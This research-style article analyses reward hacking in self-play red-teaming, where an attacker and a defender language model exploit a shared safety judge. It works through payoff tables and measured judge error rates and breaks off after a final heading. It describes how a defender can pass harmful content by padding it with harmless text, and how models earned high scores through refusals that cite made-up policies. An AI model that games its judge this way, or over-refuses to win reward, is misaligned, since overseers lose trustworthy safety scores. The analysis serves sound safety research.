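# Reward hacking in self-play red-teaming: how an attacker and a defender can learn to exploit a shared judge

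## Self-play red-teaming, its judge and Goodhart's law

Self-play red-teaming trains language models to withstand prompts written to get harmful answers. One model, the attacker, writes these prompts, and a second model, the defender, answers them. Both improve against each other over many rounds. In several designs, a single model plays both parts. An automatic judge, usually also a language model, labels each round, and the training program converts the labels into rewards.

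Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its makers can fix its faults before outsiders find them. For a chatbot, that means looking for prompts that make it insult people, leak private data or give dangerous instructions.

The training half is reinforcement learning. A model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The update uses no correct answers, and the score is its only measure of how good an output is, so training depends heavily on the judge.

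### From fixed attack lists to training both sides

Red-teamers used to write their test prompts by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to write them instead. Their attacker wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters replied, and a classifier decided whether each reply was offensive. Before the attacker was trained, 3.7% of its half a million questions drew offensive replies. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, and in the most aggressive setting the rate rose above 40%. But the attacker had converged on one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". The paper ends by suggesting that future work train the attacker and the chatbot jointly.

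Training the attacker and defender together is meant to avoid a problem on each side. A defender that trains on a fixed list of attacks gets good at resisting that list, but Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that it remains vulnerable to attackers who change strategy. An attacker that trains against a frozen defender specialises in flaws that the next version may not have. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared training against a frozen defender with joint training. The attacker with a frozen defender drifted towards a few stock themes whatever request it started from, while the attacks from joint training were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

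Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft train two models in alternation. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another one-model design, in which an outside language model scores each response from 1 to 5. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role, an evaluator whose scores feed the rewards of the other two. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) faces a collection of defenders at once. In most of these designs, a model's verdict determines who won.

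### One round of play

A round in Self-RedTeam runs like this.

1. The program draws a seed, which is a plain request, either harmful or benign. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files; its benign twin asks for one that reads public government files.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become stealthier and keep its intent. A benign seed should come out looking suspicious while remaining innocent.
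3. The defender receives the rewritten prompt, without the seed, and responds. Both roles may reason in private first, and neither has access to the other's reasoning.
4. The judge gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. The program turns the labels into two rewards. In the contest itself, whatever the defender gains the attacker loses.
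6. The program computes a learning signal for each role and updates the model with both. Since the two roles share one set of parameters here, both changes land in the same model. AdvGRPO instead freezes one model while the other trains, and swaps them every few steps.

The benign seeds are there for a reason. Without them, a defender that refused every request would win every round.

No person takes part in steps 4 to 6. If the judge mislabels a response, the wrong reward enters the update with the same weight as a correct one.

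The judge is often a guard model, a classifier built to label prompts and responses as harmful or safe. Self-RedTeam, for example, can use WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. Developers made such classifiers to moderate chatbots and score safety tests, but their labels are easy to convert into rewards. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) maps Qwen3Guard's grades of safe, controversial and unsafe to rewards of 0, ½ and 1 for the attacker. Other teams instead give a general model a scoring guide, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do with GPT-4.1.

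Human labelling is impractical mostly because there are so many responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained a defender against a safety judge, with no attacker in the loop, for 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, which makes 76,800 responses in a single run. The human audit in the same study covered 200. At half a minute per response, people would need about 640 hours to label one full run, and they would have to label each batch before the next update, because the next batch of responses depends on those labels. The commercial judge that the team tested re-scored 4,324 items for 14 US cents. Labelling would also strain the annotators, who would spend those hours reading the harmful material that a model under attack can produce.

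### The score and the thing it stands for

Let x be the attacker's rewritten prompt and y the defender's response. The judge's score is r_φ(x, y), where φ denotes the judge's parameters. In Liu and colleagues' version, the score runs from −1 to 1, and training teaches the defender to write responses that raise it and the attacker to write prompts that lower it. Real safety is r*(x, y), the score that careful and fully informed people would give the same exchange. Nobody can compute r* at the scale of training, so r_φ serves as a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of what the designers care about.

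Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the goal it stands for, or while damaging that goal. Either player can do this. The defender hacks when r_φ rises but r* stays the same or falls. The attacker, which is rewarded for lowering r_φ, hacks when it does so without making the defender's response any less safe.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They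 prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with occasional enormous gaps favouring the strong form.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures by mechanism into four kinds.

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. A noisy measure equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the top scorers also favours those with lucky errors. If a red-teamer keeps the ten best-scoring attacks out of a thousand, a few will be there only because the judge erred in their favour.

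Extremal failure happens when a measure tracks the goal over the range where someone checked it, but optimisation moves outside that range. A guard model trained on ordinary chat replies may label them well, but training then drives the defender towards replies unlike any in the guard's training data.

In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other, so changing the measure doesn't advance the goal. Safe replies tend to have a cautious tone, for example, and a defender can learn to sound cautious without changing the content of its replies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case outside red-teaming in which a judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and an automatic prompt optimiser raised its scores by wrapping every rationale in meaningless boilerplate full of them.

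Adversarial failure needs a second agent whose goal differs from that of whoever set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the measure creates the incentive, as in the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. In red-teaming, an attacker rewarded for every "harmful" label may end up producing prompts that trigger the label without any actual harm.

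The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and in a real training run it can be hard to tell which one is occurring. Self-play is unusual because, while in most machine learning an adversary might appear later, here the designers include one from the start and reward it based on the judge's labels.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect, and later work still builds on it. The paper studies how true quality changes as a model is trained harder against a proxy. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model (a network that scores responses as a human rater would) as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained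 smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and its starting point (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). When the team simply drew many responses and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gold score followed

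R(d) = d(α − βd),

which is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), another curve that rises and then falls. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak, and more training data generally helped too.

Regressional failure alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which responses move outside what the proxy had learned to score. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial failure, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might break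 down once models became capable of it. That caveat deserves some weight in self-play, where the attacker is rewarded for eliciting responses that the judge marks as unsafe.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. Models trained against ordinary judges earned steadily higher scores from the training judge but, after a while, lower scores from the gold judge. Models trained against judges that reason at length before scoring kept a high gold score, but they did so by exploiting the gold judge too. Their high-scoring responses declined the user's request, cited a made-up usage policy, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The trick also worked when GPT-4.1 was the judge on a public benchmark.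 A gold score that stays high is therefore weaker evidence of good responses than it looks when the gold standard is another model.

Where the truth is easier to check, proxy reward and accuracy can diverge very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

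Training against an imperfect judge does not always reduce real safety, and can improve it for a while. In 11 runs against the commercial judge's probability score, Lee and colleagues estimated how often the defender gave harmful responses that the judge confidently passed as safe. The estimate fell in every run, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. However, the estimate comes from a second guard model, which has the weakness just described, and the runs lasted only 300 steps. Gao's curve also rises before it falls, but the proxy score looks much the same on both sides of the peak.

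### Opponent overfitting and label noise

Two other problems resemble reward hacking and call for different remedies.

One is overfitting to a single opponent. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt style that draws harmful replies from this defender but from no other model. The judge is right every time, so r_φ and r* agree. The attacker has earned its reward without exploiting the judge, but it has learned something narrow. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early treatment of red-teaming as a game, cites an attacker trained against a fixed defender in which 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. The paper lists this collapse separately from reward hacking and claims that training both sides reduces both problems.

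The first half of that claim is well founded. A single trick stops working when the defender keeps changing, and the diversity gain in Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam fits this. The second half does not follow, because the judge can stay the same however much both players change, and a loophole in it then earns as much reward in the last round as in the first. One can separate the two problems by replacing only the defender or only the judge. If an attack fails against a new defender under the same judge, it was probably overfitted to the old one. If the same exchange loses its score under a better judge, the attacker was exploiting the first judge's mistakes.

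Ordinary label noise can also be mistaken for reward hacking. Every judge makes errors before training starts, and a defender that benefits from one by luck is not hacking the judge. Hacking is a shift in outputs over time towards those the judge wrongly rewards. In its experiments on mathematics problems, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) defines the exploitation rate as the share of responses that follow a given pattern and are wrong but still pass the judge. It accounts for existing errors by counting only the rise in this rate since step 0.

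*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a clear case of such a rise, also with right and wrong answers instead of safety. The experimenters froze the judge and measured what share of the model's wrong answers it accepted before and after one iteration of self-play. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Since the judge was frozen, the increase came only from changes in the answers.

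A flaw in the judge also has no effect until a model produces a response that triggers it. In one control run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the judge had a deliberate loophole, but only 5 of the model's 76,800 samples were the kind of response that would trigger it, and the model did not go on to exploit it. Self-play probably makes such responses more likely, because an attacker that keeps varying its prompts also varies the responses that reach the judge.

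## Which judge mistakes pay which player

When the judge makes a mistake, one player usually gains reward that the other should have had. Which player gains depends on how the designers convert labels into rewards, so it has to be worked out for a specific design. Self-RedTeam is a good example because Liu and colleagues give a formula for every part of its reward, and because its core contest is zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

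### How Self-RedTeam works

In Self-RedTeam, an instruction at the start of the model's input sets which of the two roles it plays. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues started with an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Abliteration removes most of a model's tendency to refuse. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, this starting model gave a harmful response 99.1% of the time, so nearly all of the final model's safety had to come from training.

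The seeds are 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of synthetic safety prompts, half of them harmful and half benign.

The judge is the 7-billion-parameter version of WildGuard. It does not receive either role's private reasoning, so the defender incurs no penalty for harmful material there as long as its answer looks harmless.

One of WildGuard's three labels records whether the model refused. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, points out that this can't be determined from how harmful the response is. A soup recipe and a polite refusal to provide one are both harmless, but a training method meant to discourage over-refusal has to tell them apart.

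### The reward formulas

Let Q = 1 if the judge labels the prompt harmful, H = 1 if it labels the response harmful, and F = 1 if it labels the response a refusal. Each is 0 otherwise. The defender's reward from the game has two parts:

- **Response harm:** +r_harm if H = 0, and −r_harm if H = 1.
- **Refusal:** +r_refusal if Q = F, and −r_refusal if Q ≠ F.

The refusal part rewards the defender for refusing prompts that the judge labels harmful and for answering prompts that it labels benign. In one line, the defender's game payoff is

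G = r_harm(1 − 2H) + r_refusal(1 − 2|Q − F|),

and the attacker's is −G.

Two further terms sit outside the zero-sum core. The format term gives either player +r_format if a program can split its output into reasoning and answer, and −r_format if it can't. No judge is involved, and the term soon becomes almost constant, since the model needed only about 25 training steps to bring format violations below 10%. The revision-faithfulness term applies to the attacker alone. It gives +r_revision if the judge's label for the rewritten prompt matches the class of the seed (harmful or benign), and −r_revision if it doesn't. The totals are

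R_defender = G + format term,

R_attacker = −G + format term + revision term.

Liu and colleagues leave the sizes of these rewards as symbols. Setting r_harm and r_refusal to 1 gives the following payoffs.

| Prompt label | Response label | Refusal label | Typical case if the labels are right | Defender's game payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Refusal | Plain refusal of a harmful request | +2 |
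| Harmful | Harmless | No refusal | Safe redirection of a harmful request | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Refusal | Refusal that still contains harmful content | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | No refusal | Harmful compliance | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless | No refusal | Helpful answer | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless | Refusal | Over-refusal | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | No refusal | Harmful content in reply to a harmless request | 0 |
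| Benign | Harmful | Refusal | Refusal of a harmless request, with harmful content added | −2 |

Some of these rewards are odd even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a user asks for help harassing someone, and the defender explains the law and suggests ways to settle the dispute. If the judge doesn't count this as a refusal, the defender gets 0, while a flat refusal would have gotten +2. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* instead uses a single score, and the best grade for the defender, 1 out of 5, covers both refusal and safe redirection. Its judge doesn't label the prompt and the refusal separately, so it has fewer labels to get wrong, but the score alone gives the defender no reason to answer a harmless request.

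### When the judge mislabels the prompt

Liu and colleagues do not analyse judge errors in this way. The derivation from here on uses their formulas but is not theirs.

Each label affects only one of the two parts of G, and changing the label reverses that part's sign. With both sizes set to 1, each wrong label therefore moves 2 points from one player to the other.

If the attacker disguises a harmful request well enough that the judge labels the prompt benign, this miss changes the reward for each response.

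| Defender's response to the harmful prompt | Payoff if the judge labels the prompt harmful | Payoff if it labels the prompt benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | +2 | 0 |
| Complies harmfully, and the judge catches it | −2 | 0 |
| Complies harmfully, and the judge misses it | 0 | +2 |
| Gives a harmless answer without refusing | 0 | +2 |

A correct refusal now earns 0, the same as harmful compliance that the judge catches. If the judge misses harmful responses with probability p, harmful compliance earns 2p on average, so on these prompts it earns more than refusing whenever p is above zero. The reward doesn't force the defender into harm, because a harmless answer that avoids refusing also earns +2. But it consistently discourages refusal, the response most people would want here.

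A reward of 0 also isn't neutral in training. Self-RedTeam subtracts each role's average reward across a batch and divides by the standard deviation, so the update depends on how an output compares with the rest. If the defender earns +2 in 90% of rounds late in training and 0 in the other 10%, the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the original model, a reward of +2 then enters the update as +0.33 and a reward of 0 as −3. A correct refusal of a mislabelled prompt would therefore count among the worst outputs in the batch.

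How much damage this does depends on how often the judge errs on prompts that look alike to the defender. Let m be the share of harmful prompts of some type that the judge labels benign. On average, refusing beats harmful compliance by

2r_harm(1 − p) + 2r_refusal(1 − 2m).

This holds even if the two kinds of error are not independent, because G is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With both sizes set to 1, refusing has a higher average reward than harmful compliance as long as 2m + p is below 2. If the judge misses 20% of harmful responses, it would have to mislabel more than 90% of the prompts before harmful compliance had the higher average reward. This margin is reassuring for harmful prompts in general, but less so for those a trained attacker writes, since the attacker chooses the disguise and a disguise that fools a classifier once may fool it nearly every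 time.

The tie in the table comes from setting r_harm and r_refusal equal, and a designer could avoid it by weighting response harm more heavily. If r_harm is twice r_refusal, refusing earns more on average than harmful compliance even when the judge mislabels every prompt of the type, provided it catches more than half of the harmful responses. If r_refusal is larger, harmful compliance earns more than a correct refusal on every mislabelled prompt, even when the judge catches the harm.

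The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the judge labels a harmless prompt harmful. A refusal then earns +2 and a helpful answer earns 0, the reverse of what they should earn. Weighting response harm more heavily does not help, because both responses are harmless and earn that part of the reward anyway. If the judge raises a false alarm on more than half of the harmless prompts of some type, the defender earns more reward by refusing all of them than by answering them. Self-RedTeam probably makes false alarms more common than in ordinary chat, because it instructs the attacker to make benign seeds look like attempts to break the rules.

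Over-refusal increased in some of the runs, although the cause is uncertain. Before self-play, the modified Llama answered 99.2% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. It answered 91.8% after self-play with private reasoning, and only 47.0% after self-play without it. Both versions trained with the same judge and payoffs, so false alarms can't explain the gap unless the attacker in the version without private reasoning provoked far more of them. With Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the two figures were almost the same, at 95.2% and 95.6%. The payoffs create an incentive to over-refuse, but how much a model over-refuses seems to depend on other things too.

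Either player can profit from a mislabelled prompt, and the attacker does so first. If the defender refuses a harmful prompt that the judge has labelled benign, the attacker's payoff is 0 instead of the −2 it would get with a correct label. The attacker gains the same 2 points when the defender helpfully answers a harmless prompt that the judge has labelled harmful. But the defender trains on the same labels, and once it can predict them, it can give the responses they reward and earn +2 again. The scores then match those under a perfect judge, although the defender has learned to refuse some harmless requests and to stop refusing some harmful ones.

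### When the judge mislabels the response

Errors in the response-harm label are simpler because their effect does not depend on the other two labels. A miss gives the defender 2 points more than a correct label would, and a false alarm moves 2 points from the defender to the attacker.

When the defender complies harmfully with a harmful prompt, it earns −2 if the judge labels everything correctly and 0 if the judge gets any one of the three labels wrong. It earns the top payoff of +2 only if the judge misses the harm in the response and also labels either the prompt benign or the response a refusal. If the judge recognises the harm in the response, the defender earns at most 0, even if both other labels are wrong.

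The refusal detector is the part of the judge that decides whether a response declines the request. The same mistake by the detector can help the attacker in one round and the defender in another. Suppose the defender declines in vague terms and the detector classifies the response as an answer. The defender loses 2 points for a legitimate refusal if the judge has labelled the prompt harmful, but gains 2 points for an evasive, unhelpful reply if the judge has labelled it benign. A defender could learn to refuse harmful prompts in stock phrases that the detector recognises, and to dodge harmless ones in language that it doesn't.

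The detector can also mistake an answer for a refusal. If the judge has labelled the prompt harmful, this error benefits a defender that complies while sounding as if it is refusing. The defender loses 2 points, however, when the error affects a helpful answer to a prompt labelled benign. This can happen when the answer includes a warning, so the error discourages warnings even where they would be useful.

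Some judge errors don't change the reward. The refusal part of G depends only on whether the prompt label Q and the refusal label F match, so if the judge gets both labels wrong, the reward is the same as if it had got both right. Average reward is therefore a poor guide to judge accuracy. To find these errors, researchers have to log the three labels separately and check them against human labels.

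The table below lists the effect of each error when the other labels are correct. Errors whose effect depends on the prompt label have a row for each case.

| Judge's error | Who profits | What the defender is taught |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a harmful prompt benign | The attacker if the defender refuses; the defender if it doesn't | To stop refusing harmful prompts with this kind of disguise |
| Labels a harmless prompt harmful | The attacker if the defender answers; the defender if it refuses | To refuse harmless prompts that look like this |
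| Labels a harmful response harmless | The defender | To give harmful content in forms that the judge passes |
| Labels a harmless response harmful | The attacker | To avoid harmless subjects or wording that the judge flags |
| Takes a refusal for an answer, on a harmful prompt | The attacker | To refuse in phrases that the detector recognises |
| Takes a refusal for an answer, on a benign prompt | The defender | To evade harmless requests without openly refusing |
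| Takes an answer for a refusal, on a harmful prompt | The defender | To comply while sounding as if it declines |
| Takes an answer for a refusal, on a benign prompt | The attacker | To leave caution and caveats out of helpful answers |

### Why the revision term cannot catch a mislabelled prompt

The revision-faithfulness term exists to stop intent drift, in which the attacker's rewrite no longer asks for what the harmful seed asked for. Without such a term, an attacker could turn harmful seeds into harmless prompts, and the defender would see too few real attacks. But the term does not compare the rewrite with the seed directly. If S = 1 for a harmful seed and 0 for a benign one, the term is

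r_revision(1 − 2|Q − S|).

Q is the same prompt label that the game payoff uses. Whenever that label is wrong, the revision term is wrong as well.

The consequences are easiest to see with an ideal defender, which refuses every truly harmful prompt and helpfully answers every harmless one. In this example, the judge labels all responses correctly and can err only on the prompt. If r_revision is 1 and the format term is left out, the attacker earns the following on a harmful seed.

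| What the rewrite really asks for | Judge's label for the rewrite | Game payoff | Revision term | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmful | Harmful | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Something harmful | Benign | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Something harmless | Benign | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Something harmless | Harmful | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The attacker gets its highest reward when its rewrite loses the seed's harmful intent but the judge still labels it harmful. The attacker gains in the game because the defender gave a helpful answer to a prompt that, by the judge's label, it should have refused. The attacker also gets a bonus for staying faithful to the seed, even though the rewrite didn't. For any positive reward values, such a rewrite beats a correctly labelled real attack by 2r_refusal and a mislabelled real attack by 2r_revision.

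For a benign seed, by contrast, the attacker's best rewrite is harmful but the judge still labels it benign, so the attacker is rewarded when the defender rightly refuses. In both cases, the training signal marks an ideal defender's response as a mistake.

The term helps when the judge is right, because it makes drift that the judge recognises the worst option in the table, at −3. It also removes the attacker's gain from hiding a harmful request from the judge, since with these sizes a real attack earns −1 whether or not the judge recognises it as harmful. This second effect has a drawback, because a harmful request that gets past a safety classifier is just the kind of attack a red team would like to find. Liu and colleagues' instruction to the attacker has the same tension, since it asks for a prompt that can get past the model's safeguards but adds that the safety classifier should still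 detect the prompt as harmful.

An ideal defender is an extreme case, and early in training the attacker earns much more from real attacks. The starting model complies with almost everything, and a real attack that draws a harmful response earns the attacker +3 if the judge labels everything correctly. Suppose a real attack succeeds with probability s and otherwise meets a refusal, and a harmless rewrite triggers a false alarm with probability e. The attacker then earns an average of 4s − 1 from real attacks and 4e − 3 from harmless rewrites, so harmless rewrites earn more when e is greater than s + ½. This is impossible at the start, when s is close to 1. Once only 10% of real attacks succeed, harmless rewrites earn more if they trigger a false alarm more than 60% of the time. The incentive to exploit the judge therefore grows as the defender gets safer, although the attacker still has to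 find a fairly reliable way to trigger false alarms.

These rewards describe incentives, and a model doesn't always follow its incentives. Liu and colleagues sampled 4,527 rewrites from attackers trained from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and found that 1,144 of them, about 25%, were refusals to write the attack. When the seed is harmful and the judge correctly labels such a refusal benign, the attacker gets its lowest reward in the table. Yet the attackers were still refusing between 100 and 200 steps into training. The rate was 7% with the modified Llama and about 0.1% or less with three sizes of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's general tendency to refuse, which can carry over to the attacker because both roles share one set of parameters.

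Even if the judge labelled every prompt correctly, the revision term would also miss changes of topic, because it compares only the class of the rewrite with the class of the seed. A request for help with fraud that becomes a request for help with arson still counts as faithful, because both are harmful. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. Catching this drift would require comparing the content of the seed and the rewrite directly, while catching a mislabelled prompt would require a second label from something other than the original judge.

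## How often safety judges are wrong

The incentives in the payoff tables come from judges' mistakes, so they matter more when those mistakes are common. Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its labels with human labels for the same responses. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Many papers report only agreement, the share of responses that the judge and the humans label the same way, which doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms.

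All of these numbers depend on the responses in the test as well as on the judge. A judge that does well on ordinary chatbot replies can do badly on replies that an attack or a training run has shaped.

### Ordinary test data

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges: WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They took 100 responses from a public dataset for comparing judges. Three human annotators had, by majority vote, labeled half of these responses harmful and half harmless.

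WildGuard performed best. It missed 2% of the harmful responses (1 of 50) and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones (6 of 50). With so few responses, its true miss rate could easily be 5%. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses.

General-purpose language models given a scoring guide judge safety about as well as the better guard models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 responses (93%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 91% and the older Llama Guard 2 on 84.5%. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports 91.7% agreement for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 375 responses, and *Reading Scene States* (2026) reports 92% for GPT-4o-mini on 50 responses.

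The judges behind these similar figures err in different directions. Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 disagreements with humans in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 were misses. The same model undercounted harm in *Reading Scene States*, where it put the attack success rate (ASR) at 72% and the human majority put it at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred both ways, with false alarms on 8.9% of harmless responses and misses on about 8% of harmful ones. The judge in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) was too strict. Humans overturned 11.3% of its "unsafe" labels but only about 1.7% of its "safe" labels. Used as a reward, a lenient judge would favour the defender and a strict one would favour the attacker, even if both agreed with humans 92% of the time.

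Part of the disagreement between judges and humans arises because humans also disagree with each other. In *Reading Scene States*, pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 94% of responses, so the judge was about as close to the human majority as the humans were to one another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labeled 1,050 exchanges. One marked 103 as harmful, the other marked 161, and the judge marked 163. The judge was closer to the second person than the two people were to each other.

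Human annotators can also agree less often when the responses come from attacks. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the three annotators all agreed on every response to a set of ordinary instructions, but on only 64% of the responses to an attack called Puzzler. The correct label for such responses is partly unclear, and no judge can be more accurate than the labels used to check it.

### Changes of style and added text

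Eiras and colleagues then changed the responses but kept the harmful content. First, a language model rewrote all 100 as bullet points, formal news or a story. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original human labels at least 99% of the time. A perfect judge should therefore have given nearly the same labels as before.

Bullet points made almost no difference. The story style raised the miss rate of three of the four judges. The HarmBench classifier's rose the most, from 12% to 36%, and WildGuard's misses rose from one to six. Llama Guard's misses didn't increase, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%.

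In a second test, the team added text to the responses, as a malicious model might. One change added a request to label the response as safe, another added harmless answers after the original response, and the third added them both before and after it. The table gives the miss rates.

| Judge | Original responses | Story style | Request for a "safe" label | Harmless text after | Harmless text on both sides |
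|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original responses but the highest once the team added harmless text, when it labelled all 100 padded responses harmless. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust in this test, but its miss rate still reached 94% when the added text was long enough.

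WildGuard is also the judge in Liu and colleagues' main Self-RedTeam experiments, where the defender writes the responses being judged. On these figures, a defender that complied with a harmful request and surrounded the harmful part with unrelated material could avoid the penalty for harm every time. However, Eiras and colleagues added the text themselves, and a defender in training might never learn to do this.

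Judges also make mistakes on harmless requests that lead to sensitive subjects, the kind of prompt that Self-RedTeam's attacker makes from benign seeds. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 2,869 responses from models that accept images. On benign prompts, the false-alarm rate was 23.4% and the miss rate was 42.2%. The judges flagged harmless answers for sensitive vocabulary and missed harmful content that read like neutral information.

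### Responses shaped by attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest of these comparisons, and it uses the output of real attacks. The experimenters put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, either directly or through one of four automated attacks. People then labelled 6,642 responses that a judge called StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The labels ran from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful.

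People rated only 1,437 of these responses harmful, or about 22%, so nearly four in five of the apparent successes in this sample were false alarms. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that each level has fewer responses than the one below it, so the top three of the five levels, which count as harmful, could hold at most 60%.

The experimenters next tested four other judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests.

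Moving the threshold at which a score counts as harmful did not fix this. A test that doesn't depend on the threshold is how often a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the result was 0.64 for an attack called GCG, which optimises a string of characters attached to the request. It fell to 0.48 for a version of GCG that also uses a judge's verdict as feedback, much as a self-play attacker does. One would expect this drop if the feedback taught the attack to exploit judges, but this is a single comparison.

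The near-chance accuracy was measured only on responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it does not apply to all responses. The sample leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, and it contains many responses of the kind that mislead judges. It also can't be used to estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed. WildGuard was not among the judges tested. But an attacker in self-play earns its reward from responses that a judge has flagged, so the sample is close to the data that matter for the attacker.

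These errors change which attack looks strongest. The paper corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that humans confirm. In its main comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly label a response harmful. The correction doesn't account for harmful responses the judge misses, so it can only lower an ASR. If a judge misses many of them, the ASR would also need an upward correction.

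Attacks also make the prompt label less accurate, and in Self-RedTeam that label determines whether a refusal raises or lowers the defender's reward. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard on harmful HarmBench requests rewritten by five attacks. Qwen3Guard missed none of the rewrites from AutoDAN and about 1% of those from GCG. For AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers new strategies as it goes, it missed between 23% and 48%, depending on the attack's target model. Li and colleagues were promoting their own classifier, and their figures appear to count every rewrite as harmful, even if it had lost the original intent. At a 48% miss rate, refusing would still earn more on average than harmful compliance under Self-RedTeam's payoffs with equal reward sizes, but the advantage would be about half as large as with a perfect judge.

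### Answers that only sound harmful

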